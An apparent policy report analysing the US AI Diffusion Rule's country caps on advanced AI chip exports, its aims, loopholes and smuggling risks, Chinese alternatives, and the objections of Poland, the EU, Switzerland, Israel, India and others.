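BIS chose a cap, which is more complicated than a ban or unrestricted sale, because it had two aims that are hard to combine. It wanted foreign customers to use American AI technology, and it wanted to control where the largest clusters of chips are built. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, add a third aim, leverage for deals with other governments.

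The rule had supporters in both parties. The Carnegie Endowment names Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; Matt Pottinger, a security official in Trump's first term; and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against it.

BIS never enforced the cap, so nobody can measure its effect on smuggling, chip sales or the location of data centers. Both sides relied on projections and on experience with other controls. At least one forecast has already failed, since CSIS thought in February 2025 that the Trump administration would more likely than not keep the rule and expand it.

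### The case against a ban

A ban on sales to everyone except the exempt allies would have treated India and Poland much as Washington treats China. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the rule's preamble that foreign companies may find useful applications that American firms would miss. It also expected American developers to need large clusters abroad, partly to serve foreign customers well.

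A ban would also have cost American chip companies revenue they could have spent developing better chips. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) describes a cycle in which strong foreign sales pay for investment at home, which produces the next generation of hardware. Brookings uses this argument against the cap, but it applies more strongly to a ban.

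Lost customers can be hard to win back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* gives the example of Britain, which banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020 and faced spending $650 million and seven years to replace it. A country that built its first big AI data centers with Huawei chips would face similar expense and delay if it later preferred Nvidia. But the difficulty of switching also protects Nvidia where it is already established, because its customers have written their programs for its software, CUDA. The danger of losing a market for good is therefore greatest in countries that have not yet built many AI data centers.

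### The case against free sale

Cloud companies build where electricity is cheap and permits come quickly, which is not always in countries that are close US partners. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) counted about 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity that companies were adding in Malaysia within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

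On *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded when the rule came out, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, compared this trend with the history of chip manufacturing. Foreign governments had subsidized chip factories for decades, and the US share of world production fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20%. The US government then had to spend billions to recover some of that share. Goodrich saw the rule as an attempt to keep data centers from moving abroad in the same way, since Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could afford to pay American companies to build there.

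There was little sign, however, that the largest clusters would leave the United States. According to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data-center capacity was in the United States, and more than three-quarters was there or in the exempt allies. Companies were also preparing more than ten US sites of around a gigawatt each. xAI put its record-sized Colossus 2 in Memphis, although BIS had never enforced the cap. This is only weak evidence that the cap was unnecessary, because large foreign projects take years to build and Washington still required licenses for the Gulf states. It suggests that the cap would have mattered more for the next-largest projects, in countries such as Malaysia, India and Brazil, than for the largest sites.

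BIS also argued that if the largest clusters and the most advanced models spread in stages, governments would have time to study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before it was available everywhere.

A capped country would still have had enough computing power for most purposes. Goodrich pointed out that the supercomputer that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory uses to model nuclear weapons has about 44,000 GPUs, fewer than the 50,000 H100s that each cap allowed. The rule put no new limits on using American models over the internet. It also did not limit capped countries' purchases of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay below the control threshold. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

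### Does a volume limit stop diversion?

BIS claimed only that the caps would "limit the risk of diversion". A dishonest buyer with a license could still send its chips to China, but it would have fewer to send. CSIS describes this as an attempt to "depressurize" the worldwide flow of chips, so that less surplus could reach China. Scarcity might also have made smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have had to outbid local companies that wanted the chips.

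The country cap was loose, though. A smuggling network could have moved to another country once the first had reached its cap, and ten countries' caps add up to 500,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward the cap. Patel and colleagues call this a loophole and expected smugglers to exploit it through shell companies, which Huawei had used to buy chips and manufacturing equipment. A hundred shell companies, each ordering up to the annual limit for small orders, could have obtained 170,000 H100s a year.

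BIS would at least have received a certification for each of those orders, more than it had received from Malaysian resellers before the rule. The exception for small orders would have loosened the controls in the Gulf states, where every H100 had needed a license.

Remote access was harder to limit with a cap because BIS counted chips by location rather than by user. The cap would have restricted how many chips an unvalidated Malaysian data center could own and rent out, but a Chinese customer could still have rented a large share of them.

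Patel and colleagues believe Washington deliberately left Chinese companies such as ByteDance some access to American cloud services. If those companies came to depend on American providers, Washington could later cut them off. By this reasoning, a Chinese customer is less worrying in an American-owned data center than in one over which Washington has little influence. A cap on local owners would then make sense even though Chinese companies keep remote access.

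### A fixed limit for improving chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told BIS that the caps did not allow for how fast demand for computing power was growing. Some of its members had seen the TPP of their products rise almost fourfold in two years and expected it to double or triple again. The association made this point about the limit on small orders, but it applies equally to the country cap.

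As chips improve, a cap fixed in TPP allows fewer of them but roughly the same total computing power. A capped country therefore does not become much worse off in absolute terms, but it does fall behind everyone else. BIS's ceilings for validated companies rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country cap stayed the same.

A fixed cap would have served Washington's purpose if the goal was to keep capped countries behind the leading developers. But it would have become less effective each year at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, because developers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware. A week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, and charged about 4% as much for access.

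In *Silent Saboteurs*, a study by the consultancy Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) expected the leading companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods and use the savings to train more powerful models, so they did not conclude from its success that large clusters had lost their value. If they were right, a capped country would be able to do more with its chips every year but would still fall further behind the leaders.

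Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told ChinaTalk that the threshold for controlled chips could become outdated because processors for ordinary computers are improving. He suggested that a future version of Apple's most powerful chip might be fast enough to fall under the control. He wanted officials to keep checking the thresholds against new evidence, which might justify raising or tightening them.

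The Bureau of Industry and Security said its three-year figures would give companies predictability. It set none for later years because, it said, security needs, international politics and the AI industry were all changing. But all three were also likely to change before the end of 2027. CSIS proposed revising the limits every year, which would suit the technology better but make planning harder for data-center companies, which borrow heavily and need years to earn the money back.

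### Could Chinese suppliers fill the gap?

Nvidia and Oracle argued that the rule would give most of the world market to Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". The Carnegie Endowment considers some of this opposition self-serving, since both companies would have lost business, but it takes the argument about Chinese competition seriously. Officials had spent much of the previous year debating whether China could replace American chips abroad.

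In early 2025 China could not supply other countries with advanced AI chips on a large scale. CSIS put the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest generation. Of the 263 AI models for which the research group Epoch AI knew the hardware, only two had used Ascend chips. Goodrich said that nobody had found a data center outside China with Chinese chips equivalent to even 10,000 H100s. Goujon and colleagues found that Huawei was building data centers abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but without the hardware for AI.

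Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, projected that China would make 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, each of which performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

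These figures can be compared with the country cap of 790 million TPP:

| Estimate | Ascend chips | Country caps they could fill |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, by the end of 2025 | 1,800,000 | 10 to 15 if all were 910Bs, 28 if all were 910Cs |
| Kessler, 2025 | 200,000 at most | About 3 if all were 910Cs |
| Bloomberg, plan for 2026 | 600,000 | 9 to 10 |

A supply of chips equal to ten caps could have made a real difference in Malaysia, India and the few other capped countries with large projects. But China would have had to take those chips from its own companies, and Goodrich reported that Huawei was already struggling to fill orders from Baidu and Tencent.

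The shortage might not last. Goujon and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's chips, had raised the usable share of its Ascend production from 20% to 40% in a year. Dutch and Japanese companies could still service the machines in Chinese chip factories. Huawei also had about six months to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, because newspapers reported the planned US restrictions before they took effect. Heim thought the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China would remain unable to export AI chips just because it could not export them yet.

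Even a few exports of Chinese chips could have political value. Goodrich suggested that China might use more H20s at home and send some of its own chips to a handful of prominent foreign projects, then present those projects as proof that the American rule had failed. He advised looking at total export volumes before drawing conclusions from such projects.

Brookings expected countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in supply chains outside US control. CSIS imagined a group of capped countries developing mid-range chips together, perhaps with RISC-V, a chip standard that anyone may use. Either effort would take years, and Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule to almost any chip powerful enough to be useful.

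Chinese AI models were a more immediate alternative. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and run it on any suitable hardware, including American chips. Goujon and colleagues thought its rapid adoption threatened the assumption that foreign developers would build on American models by default. A cap on chips offered little protection against this competition, and CSIS feared that the cap would make free models more appealing to countries with limited computing power.

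### Who gains from scarcity

If a country wants more chips than its cap allows, each chip becomes worth more there than elsewhere, and whoever has permission to import one gains the difference. BIS did not plan to auction its licenses or charge for them, so the gain would have gone to companies that applied early and to those with validated end user status.

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that companies would apply sooner and for larger quantities than they needed, partly to block competitors. BIS required a firm purchase order, but that would not have prevented early orders. The association added that a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap. The risk was greatest while such a company was waiting for validated status. Patel and colleagues saw a similar risk for the company itself, which could end up over the limit if it kept buying chips during the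 wait and BIS then rejected it.

Brookings compared the companies with universal validated status to a cartel and expected them to influence how officials interpreted the rules. It predicted higher prices for advanced chips and lower worldwide demand for American ones. Both could happen if prices rose in capped countries while the chips those countries could not buy became available elsewhere.

Brookings also assumed that the limits on validated companies would restrict them severely. It argued that each company would concentrate on about three capped countries, because three shares of 7% would use up most of its 25% allowance. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that all the major US cloud companies would stay well within the 25% limit for several years. The 7% limit was a problem mainly in Malaysia, where Microsoft's plans came close to it and Oracle's far exceeded it. According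 to CSIS, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there.

Customers willing to rent from Microsoft, Google or Amazon would therefore have noticed little scarcity, though those who wanted to own their chips would have noticed more. Patel and colleagues call the rule "regulatory capture" by these three companies, meaning that it served the companies' interests at their competitors' expense. Yet the host of ChinaTalk observed that none of the three supported it. Goodrich replied that companies rarely welcome new supervision of their main business, even when they can cope with it better than their rivals.

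CSIS explains how the pressure would have affected a local data-center owner who borrowed billions to construct a building with the cooling and power that Nvidia's newest chips need. The owner would have to repay the loan even without chips, and waiting for national validated status could be ruinous, so the owner would lease the building to an American cloud company that could fill it at once. CSIS expected some business to leave capped countries altogether and thought Australia, which had no cap and about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, would benefit most.

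It is less clear how much Nvidia would have lost. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that the company could not simply sell the same chips in the West, because there were not enough data centers to hold them. For 2026, however, the Washington research institute CNAS describes chip production itself as a binding constraint. When customers are competing for every available chip, Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips that a capped country is not allowed to buy, so a cap costs it little immediate revenue. It could still lose future customers in capped countries.

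### Chips as a bargaining tool

With a cap, Washington could offer more chips in return for stricter security. If it sold chips freely, it would have no extra access to offer, and under a complete ban it would have to make an exception before it could offer any. In a RAND paper partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Heim calls computing power a "strategic leverage point" for shaping the spread of AI. The United States had already used this leverage in its agreement with G42.

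The cap would have strengthened Washington's position with countries such as Malaysia, which had previously bought chips without a license. But it might have weakened that position in the Gulf, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could each have imported up to 50,000 H100s without making any new promise.

Washington's offer to governments, a doubled cap, was also modest. It would have allowed Malaysia about 128 megawatts of H100s, a small fraction of the capacity planned there. CSIS recommended a middle tier between the capped countries and the exempt allies, for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get higher caps and faster approvals.

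Goodrich doubted that many of these countries needed large clusters of their own. He argued that Thailand would benefit more from spending $5 billion on using AI throughout its economy than on a national AI data center. CSIS accepted that few capped countries were likely to lead in AI research, but considered telling them they were "not allowed to try" a different matter. It expected resentment to push them toward other suppliers over time, weakening the leverage the cap was supposed to create.

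### Licensing and verification as alternatives

BIS could have relied on case-by-case licensing, as it already did in the Gulf. Licensing lets officials examine each buyer and set conditions to match the risk, without deciding in advance how many chips a whole country should have. But the G42 agreement took months, and a company cannot easily plan a data center without knowing what officials will decide or when.

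The cap would not have removed this work, because unvalidated companies would still have needed a license for large purchases. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the resources to run such a system worldwide while the government was cutting staff.

End-user verification is a more direct response to smuggling. Goodrich described reports that a data center's operators packed up their equipment and shipped it out after Nvidia had inspected the site to confirm that its chips were installed. Neither a country cap nor a license review based on documents would have exposed that fraud. The regular chip counts and location checks required of validated companies would have been more likely to expose it.

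Heim favored supervising the use of computing power as well as the movement of chips. A trusted cloud company can check its customers, watch for suspicious activity and cut off access, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. But compliance is expensive. Large American cloud companies already had lawyers, security staff and FedRAMP certification, but Goodrich wondered whether a small cloud company in Nepal could complete the process.

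Verification also does not limit how much computing power a country has. Inspectors could confirm that half a million chips were still in Riyadh, but if Washington thought that was too many, it would need a limit on quantity. If its main concern is smuggling, it could drop the country cap and require verification from every large buyer. An honest company in India would then not have to compete for a share of a national quota, but BIS would have many more data centers to inspect.

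## Poland, the European Commission and the division of the EU

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its caps country by country, even within the European Union, where goods cross borders without customs checks. Ten of the 27 members were exempt allies: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate on the rule, lists the 17 with caps. Four were older members: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. The other 13 had joined since 2004: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Malta and Cyprus.

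Fourteen of the 17 EU countries subject to the caps were NATO members. In Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), the German AI researcher Holger Hoos could not think of a reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg.

### Poland's protest, January to May 2025

The rule came at an awkward time for the Polish government, which had announced plans in November 2024 to invest 1 billion zloty (about €235 million) in AI, including a Polish language model. Days before the rule came out, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, told parliament that Poland would become a European leader in building "AI factories", according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI chip exports* (2025).

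Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, reacted first, on Polish Radio on January 15. He said the cap would not halt Polish AI development in 2025 or 2026 but would be a problem in the long term. He also objected to the "arbitrary nature" of American decisions, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning*. The Polish embassy in Washington had already asked for an explanation.

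Gawkowski was angrier. In the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), he calls the decision "incomprehensible" and demands that Washington treat all EU countries alike. His ministry said nobody had consulted it. He told reporters that the US administration did not understand "that it has a loyal ally".

On the same day a deputy foreign minister, Jakub Wiśniewski, met the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting with US Ambassador* (2025) is much milder than Gawkowski's remarks. It says that Poland expressed concern and that the American side promised further consultations "on the technical and political levels". President Biden had five days left in office. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* says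 that Poland never got a clear answer from his administration.

Poland then turned to the Trump administration. On February 6, Standerski told a parliamentary committee that the talks would run until mid-May and warned that the rule could affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe (Polskie Radio, *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue*, 2025). Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the Paris AI summit that month. In March, Standerski told Erling of Reuters that he saw "a big chance" of Poland joining the exempt allies.

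By spring the Polish government had a more specific worry, that the cap would discourage Google and Microsoft from investing in Polish data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Quartz's *The Trump administration is being asked to relax some AI chip rules* (2025). The country cap itself would not have prevented this investment, because an American cloud company with universal validated end user status could have placed up to 7% of its computing power in Poland without using any of Poland's allocation. Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024, and 7% of that year's purchases alone would be about 34,000 chips, two-thirds of a country cap.

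Poland would still have been at a disadvantage. Microsoft's Polish sites would have counted toward the company's overall limit for capped countries, and Microsoft would have had to notify BIS before sending chips to a new site there. Neither condition would have applied in Germany. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, so Poland never learned whether its lobbying would have moved it to the exempt group.

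### The Commission's statement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded on the day of the announcement. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade said they were concerned about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that it was in America's economic and security interest for the EU to buy American chips without limits, because the EU was a close security partner and "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

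The statement does not mention the single market or claim that the rule broke any law. A few days later, the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs) warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of harm to national AI industries. Members of the European Parliament also raised the single-market concern in a formal question to the Commission. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reports that by February 11 it was one of the main concerns in the comments the EU was preparing for BIS.

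The Commission wanted one response from all 27 members and asked governments to tell it about any talks of their own with Washington. It had reason to worry about separate deals, because BIS offered higher caps to individual countries and Poland was already asking to join the exempt group. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an assessment for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) advised the capped members to lobby together.

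The talks made little progress. On February 19, Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior Commission trade official, told a parliamentary committee that the United States had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice". He said negotiations were on hold while American officials waited for decisions on AI policy, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy for responding to Donald Trump's trade threats*.

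### National caps in a single market

EU treaties forbid member states from limiting the quantity of goods they trade with each other, with narrow exceptions such as public security. The treaties do not bind the United States, but if Germany had stopped a shipment of Nvidia servers to Austria to enforce the US cap on Austria, it would have been restricting trade inside the EU.

Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have on Europe?*, asks whether the importer in this German-Austrian case would have needed a license in Austria. Under US export law, the shipment would have been a re-export, and the company sending the chips would have needed permission from BIS. The German buyer's certification also required this permission. The legal duty was fairly clear, but no customs officer would have checked for compliance.

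This would have mattered more for small shipments than for large data centers. A few hundred chips fit in a truck, but a data center big enough to use up a whole cap needs a large grid connection and is hard to hide from BIS, which could have refused further chips to the company responsible.

A Polish company could also have rented computing power in Germany without moving any chips, except to train the largest models. The cap would then have done little to restrict Polish companies' access to computing power, but it would have given investors a reason to build in Germany rather than Poland. Poland would have lost the construction work, the tax revenue and the control that comes with having the machines on its own territory.

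The rule also treated companies differently by nationality, so a Polish company would have needed a license for a large data center even in Frankfurt, where a German competitor would not. The commissioners' phrase "and their companies" covers this problem, which free movement of goods would not have solved.

Portugal has the only documented case of a data center project moving while the rule was pending. In spring 2025 the Spanish property company Merlin cut a planned data center near Lisbon to a third of its original size. Its chief executive told shareholders that it had taken 72 megawatts out of Portugal and added 78 in Madrid. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory to Portugal* (2025) attributes the change to the American limits. But the executive gave no reason in the quoted remarks, and a Spanish company may have had other reasons to expand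 at home.

### The Baltic states and Portugal

Estonia's government objected as bluntly as Poland's. Prime Minister Kristen Michal complained that Poland and the Baltic states, which he counted among NATO's biggest contributors, were "all on list number 2". His foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the decision "completely ungrounded, thoughtless, and harmful" and an error for Washington to correct. Both statements appear in The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025).

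Lithuania's economy minister, Lukas Savickas, asked what mistakes his country had made to lose American trust. Lithuanian importers were less worried. 3RTechnology, the country's largest importer of Nvidia products, said the rule would not affect it. Its turnover was about €3 million in 2024, and it believed the restrictions started at imports of about €90 million (Deveikis, 2025, *Will Lithuania be affected by US chip export controls?*).

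About once a week, someone messaged the same importer asking for 100 AI accelerators at €25,000 each. One such order would have nearly equaled its annual turnover. The company was suspicious of these requests and thought Washington might have wanted to stop sanctions evasion through Lithuania. If so, a country cap was a poor tool, because an order for 100 H100s was far below the annual limit for small orders and even below the size at which a seller had to notify BIS before shipping.

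The Portuguese government said less in public. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases* reports, citing a source, that the government had sent its arguments to Washington, but two ministries gave the outlet no comment. The US embassy in Lisbon said it had "nothing to share" about the reasons for the cap and suggested submitting comments to BIS.

ECO News attributes Portugal's cap to its ties with China, whose state holds large stakes in the Portuguese energy companies EDP and REN and in the bank BCP. But in 2023 Portugal had in effect banned Huawei from its 5G networks, going further than most EU members. Ties with China also cannot explain every cap. Lithuania had one despite a long dispute with Beijing, which had downgraded diplomatic relations in 2021 after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius.

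### Would the cap have limited anyone in the EU?

Wójtowicz and Zaręba estimated that Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs in January 2025, mainly in universities and research centers. They described this as 10% of the cap, and Standerski gave a similar figure. But chips already in the country did not count toward the cap, so Poland could still have added 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

To use its full cap of 50,000 chips, Poland would have had to go from 5,000 chips to 55,000, multiplying its stock by about 2.2 every year for three years. The government planned to double Poland's computing capacity with public funds in 2025. If the whole country had doubled its stock every year for three years, it would have added 35,000 chips, or 70% of the cap. If many of the original 5,000 were older and slower than the H100, Poland would have stayed even further below the limit.

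Wójtowicz and Zaręba therefore expected only minor effects at first. They thought 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but too few for private companies in Poland to build leading models in the long term.

Estimates based on existing chips can miss a sudden large project. Portugal's national supercomputer, Deucalion, has about 130 GPUs, and Rui Oliveira, who directs a Portuguese computing center, joked that anyone who bought 1,000 H100s would be in the news. Yet developers were planning Portuguese data centers on a completely different scale. The Commission also wanted to support at least five AI "gigafactories" somewhere in the EU, with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. The table compares these plans with a single country cap:

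| Project | Planned size | Country caps needed with H100s | Country caps needed with GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that Merlin dropped near Lisbon | 72 megawatts | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Start Campus data center in Sines, Portugal | 1,200 megawatts | 19 | 48 |
| One EU gigafactory | 100,000 chips | 2 | 7.6 |

The figures for the two Portuguese sites are upper limits because they assume that AI servers would use all the electricity. American cloud companies with universal status could also have rented space there without using Portugal's cap. But in October 2025 the British cloud company Nscale announced that it would install 12,600 GB300s for Microsoft in Sines. Under an ordinary license, that order alone would have used about 96% of Portugal's cap.

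The cap was thus unlikely to limit Lithuania, and would have limited Poland only if a large commercial project had arrived before 2028. Portugal could have reached it within a year or two. The cap was an immediate problem for a gigafactory. A Commission official told ECO News that access to chips was among the "relevant practical considerations" for any large project, although capped countries were free to apply.

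### Washington's offer and the complaint about status

The Biden administration responded to concerns about supply by advertising three ways to get more chips. Euronews' *Biden administration's new rules on exporting AI chips provoke industry pushback* (2025) lists them as small orders, a doubled cap and higher limits for approved institutions. Small orders alone would have met the needs of most European universities, and a doubled cap would have met any likely Polish demand through 2027.

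These routes worked less well for a gigafactory. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would have used up a doubled cap. If it used 100,000 GB300s instead, it would have needed 6 billion TPP (total processing performance), more than the roughly 5.1 billion that a company with national validated status could have had in one country in 2027.

None of the routes dealt with Poland's complaint about its standing. President Andrzej Duda said that Washington had put his country in "the second basket", outside the group it trusted most. The founder of the Polish AI company Synerise wrote that it might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), which translates both remarks, points out that Washington trusted Poland with F-35 fighter jets. That is good evidence of confidence in the Polish armed forces, but weaker evidence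 that Polish officials would notice a private reseller sending chips to China.

The offer of a doubled cap emphasized the difference in status, because Poland would have had to give assurances that BIS did not require from France, which could import without limit. A Polish company seeking validated status would have had to give BIS a list of its customers, while a French company buying chips for a data center in France only had to sign a certification.

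BIS could have justified the division with evidence that Poland controlled its exports badly, but it published none. EU members share one regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, so the law in Poland was largely the same as in France, though some members add national controls. Each country issues its own licenses and prosecutes its own smugglers, so enforcement may well have differed.

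Standerski also raised an objection that more chips would not have resolved. In remarks translated by Small Wars Journal, he said that governments could not plan multi-year public purchases around a map that a new administration might redraw.

The Trump administration later accepted the complaint about status. BIS said in its May 2025 announcement that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted in The Portugal News, 2025).

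The EU also tried to address the American concern about diversion. All members agreed in May 2025 to tighten their own controls on AI, quantum and chip technology, partly to build trust with Washington over Nvidia processors, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Export controls on critical new technologies to be strengthened to prevent their military use* (2025). In a trade deal that summer, the EU pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to keep them from reaching "destinations of concern", as Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy* reports. The security commitment applied equally to France and Poland. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, describes such chip purchases as a way to avoid higher tariffs and new export controls.

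## Objections from partners outside the EU, and the fear of dependence on Washington

Few governments of capped countries outside the EU protested as loudly as Poland did. Switzerland and Israel asked Washington for better treatment, while India, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates said little in public and tried to negotiate. Some had much more to lose than others because they were planning far larger data centers.

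### Switzerland

The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told a Sunday newspaper that the American categories were hard to understand. He wondered whether Washington had security concerns or wanted "to slow down development in Switzerland", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. He also thought the United States was hurting itself. According to Digitec, a Swiss retailer's magazine, he argued that research at the federal university ETH Zurich, which relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, leads to innovations that matter to Americans.

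Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 H100-class Nvidia chips. These did not count toward the cap, and a second machine of the same power would have used only about a fifth of it. But CH++, an association that promotes Swiss science and technology, estimated that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60% of the cap. It put the cap at about 16,500 chips because it counted the newest generation instead of H100s.

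Maria Grazia Giuffreda, the supercomputing center's associate director, was more worried about later years. The center had enough chips for now but was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, a period for which BIS had set no allocation. Marcel Salathé, an AI researcher at the federal university in Lausanne, said nobody could plan five years ahead without knowing whether orders would be filled.

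In April 2025 the Swiss economic secretariat confirmed that it had hired Akin Gump, an American law firm with a large lobbying business, to help it get full access to AI chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* cites newspaper reports that the contract also covered lobbying against the 31% tariff President Trump had just announced on Swiss goods.

### Israel

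Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for a waiver in Washington on February 7, 2025, when he met Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Lutnick promised nothing. Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025) quotes a senior official as saying "we can't start making exceptions right now" because national security was at stake. Three days after the meeting, Netanyahu nevertheless said the Americans were planning to lift the restriction, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*.

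Most Israeli companies and institutions would have stayed within the limit for small orders. The greater danger, according to Globes, was that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would build their data centers in exempt countries instead, and that Israeli founders would start AI companies there. High tech produces roughly 17% of Israel's economic output and more than half of its exports, according to the Israel Innovation Authority (2026).

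Israel's Defense Ministry was worried about its own supply. Elad Dvir, the head of its AI branch, told a parliamentary committee that Israel was "increasingly losing our security independence". Calcalist's *Israel's defense AI ambitions caught in the crossfire of U.S. chip policy* reports that the defense establishment brought forward chip purchases it had planned for 2026. Israeli buyers could still stock up because they generally needed no license until sellers had to comply with the new rule in May.

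The new rule did not ban exports of advanced AI chips to Israel, although Calcalist describes it as a ban. Dvir's concern did not depend on a ban, because under the rule the ministry would have had to explain to Washington what it was going to do with the chips.

Israeli commentators suspected that their country had a cap because it had not signed an agreement, which Washington had wanted since 2021, to keep sensitive technology from leaking to China. Globes reports that an earlier Israeli government fell before it could sign one, and that Netanyahu's government did not treat the matter as urgent. Ariel Sobelman of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies thought that completing those talks was the way for Israel to join the exempt group.

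This explanation is plausible for Israel, although BIS never confirmed it. A later Globes article, *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*, extends it to Poland, Switzerland, India and others, claiming that none of them regulates exports to China. That is wrong for Poland at least, since the EU's export rules cover exports to China.

### India

Three days after BIS issued the rule, unnamed Indian officials told the news agency PTI that several ministries were "evaluating the impact". India's semiconductor association expected little short-term effect but thought uncertainty over licenses could hold back large projects. Rediff's *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025), which carries the PTI report, gives the national AI program's target as just over 10,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the cap.

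Private plans were much larger. CSIS counted about 3,000 megawatts of planned data-center capacity in India. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance, wanted to build another 3,000 megawatts at one site in Gujarat for $20 billion to $30 billion. The maximum number of H100s allowed under the cap would have used about 2% of that site's power. CSIS still ranks India behind Malaysia among the countries with the most to lose, because more of India's AI infrastructure was tied to American cloud companies, which were subject to separate limits.

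In February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed on a technology partnership called TRUST, partly to speed up the construction of American AI infrastructure in India, which the Diffusion Rule would have restricted. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) describes a meeting in April where officials and executives from both countries discussed this conflict. An executive of an American chip company expected India to exceed its cap soon, because about 17,000 next-generation chips would be enough to reach it. The executive also thought the 7% limit on each cloud company's computing power in a capped country could interfere with American investment plans.

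The participants generally accepted the rule's purpose. They asked Washington to base caps on population, AI use and a country's "friendliness" to the United States, rather than to give caps up. The population criterion would have helped India far more than Switzerland, Israel or Singapore.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore avoided open criticism. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told parliament on February 18, 2025, that his country was "in good company with about 150 other countries". He would not say whether the cap was a problem, because answering could weaken Singapore's negotiating position, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025).

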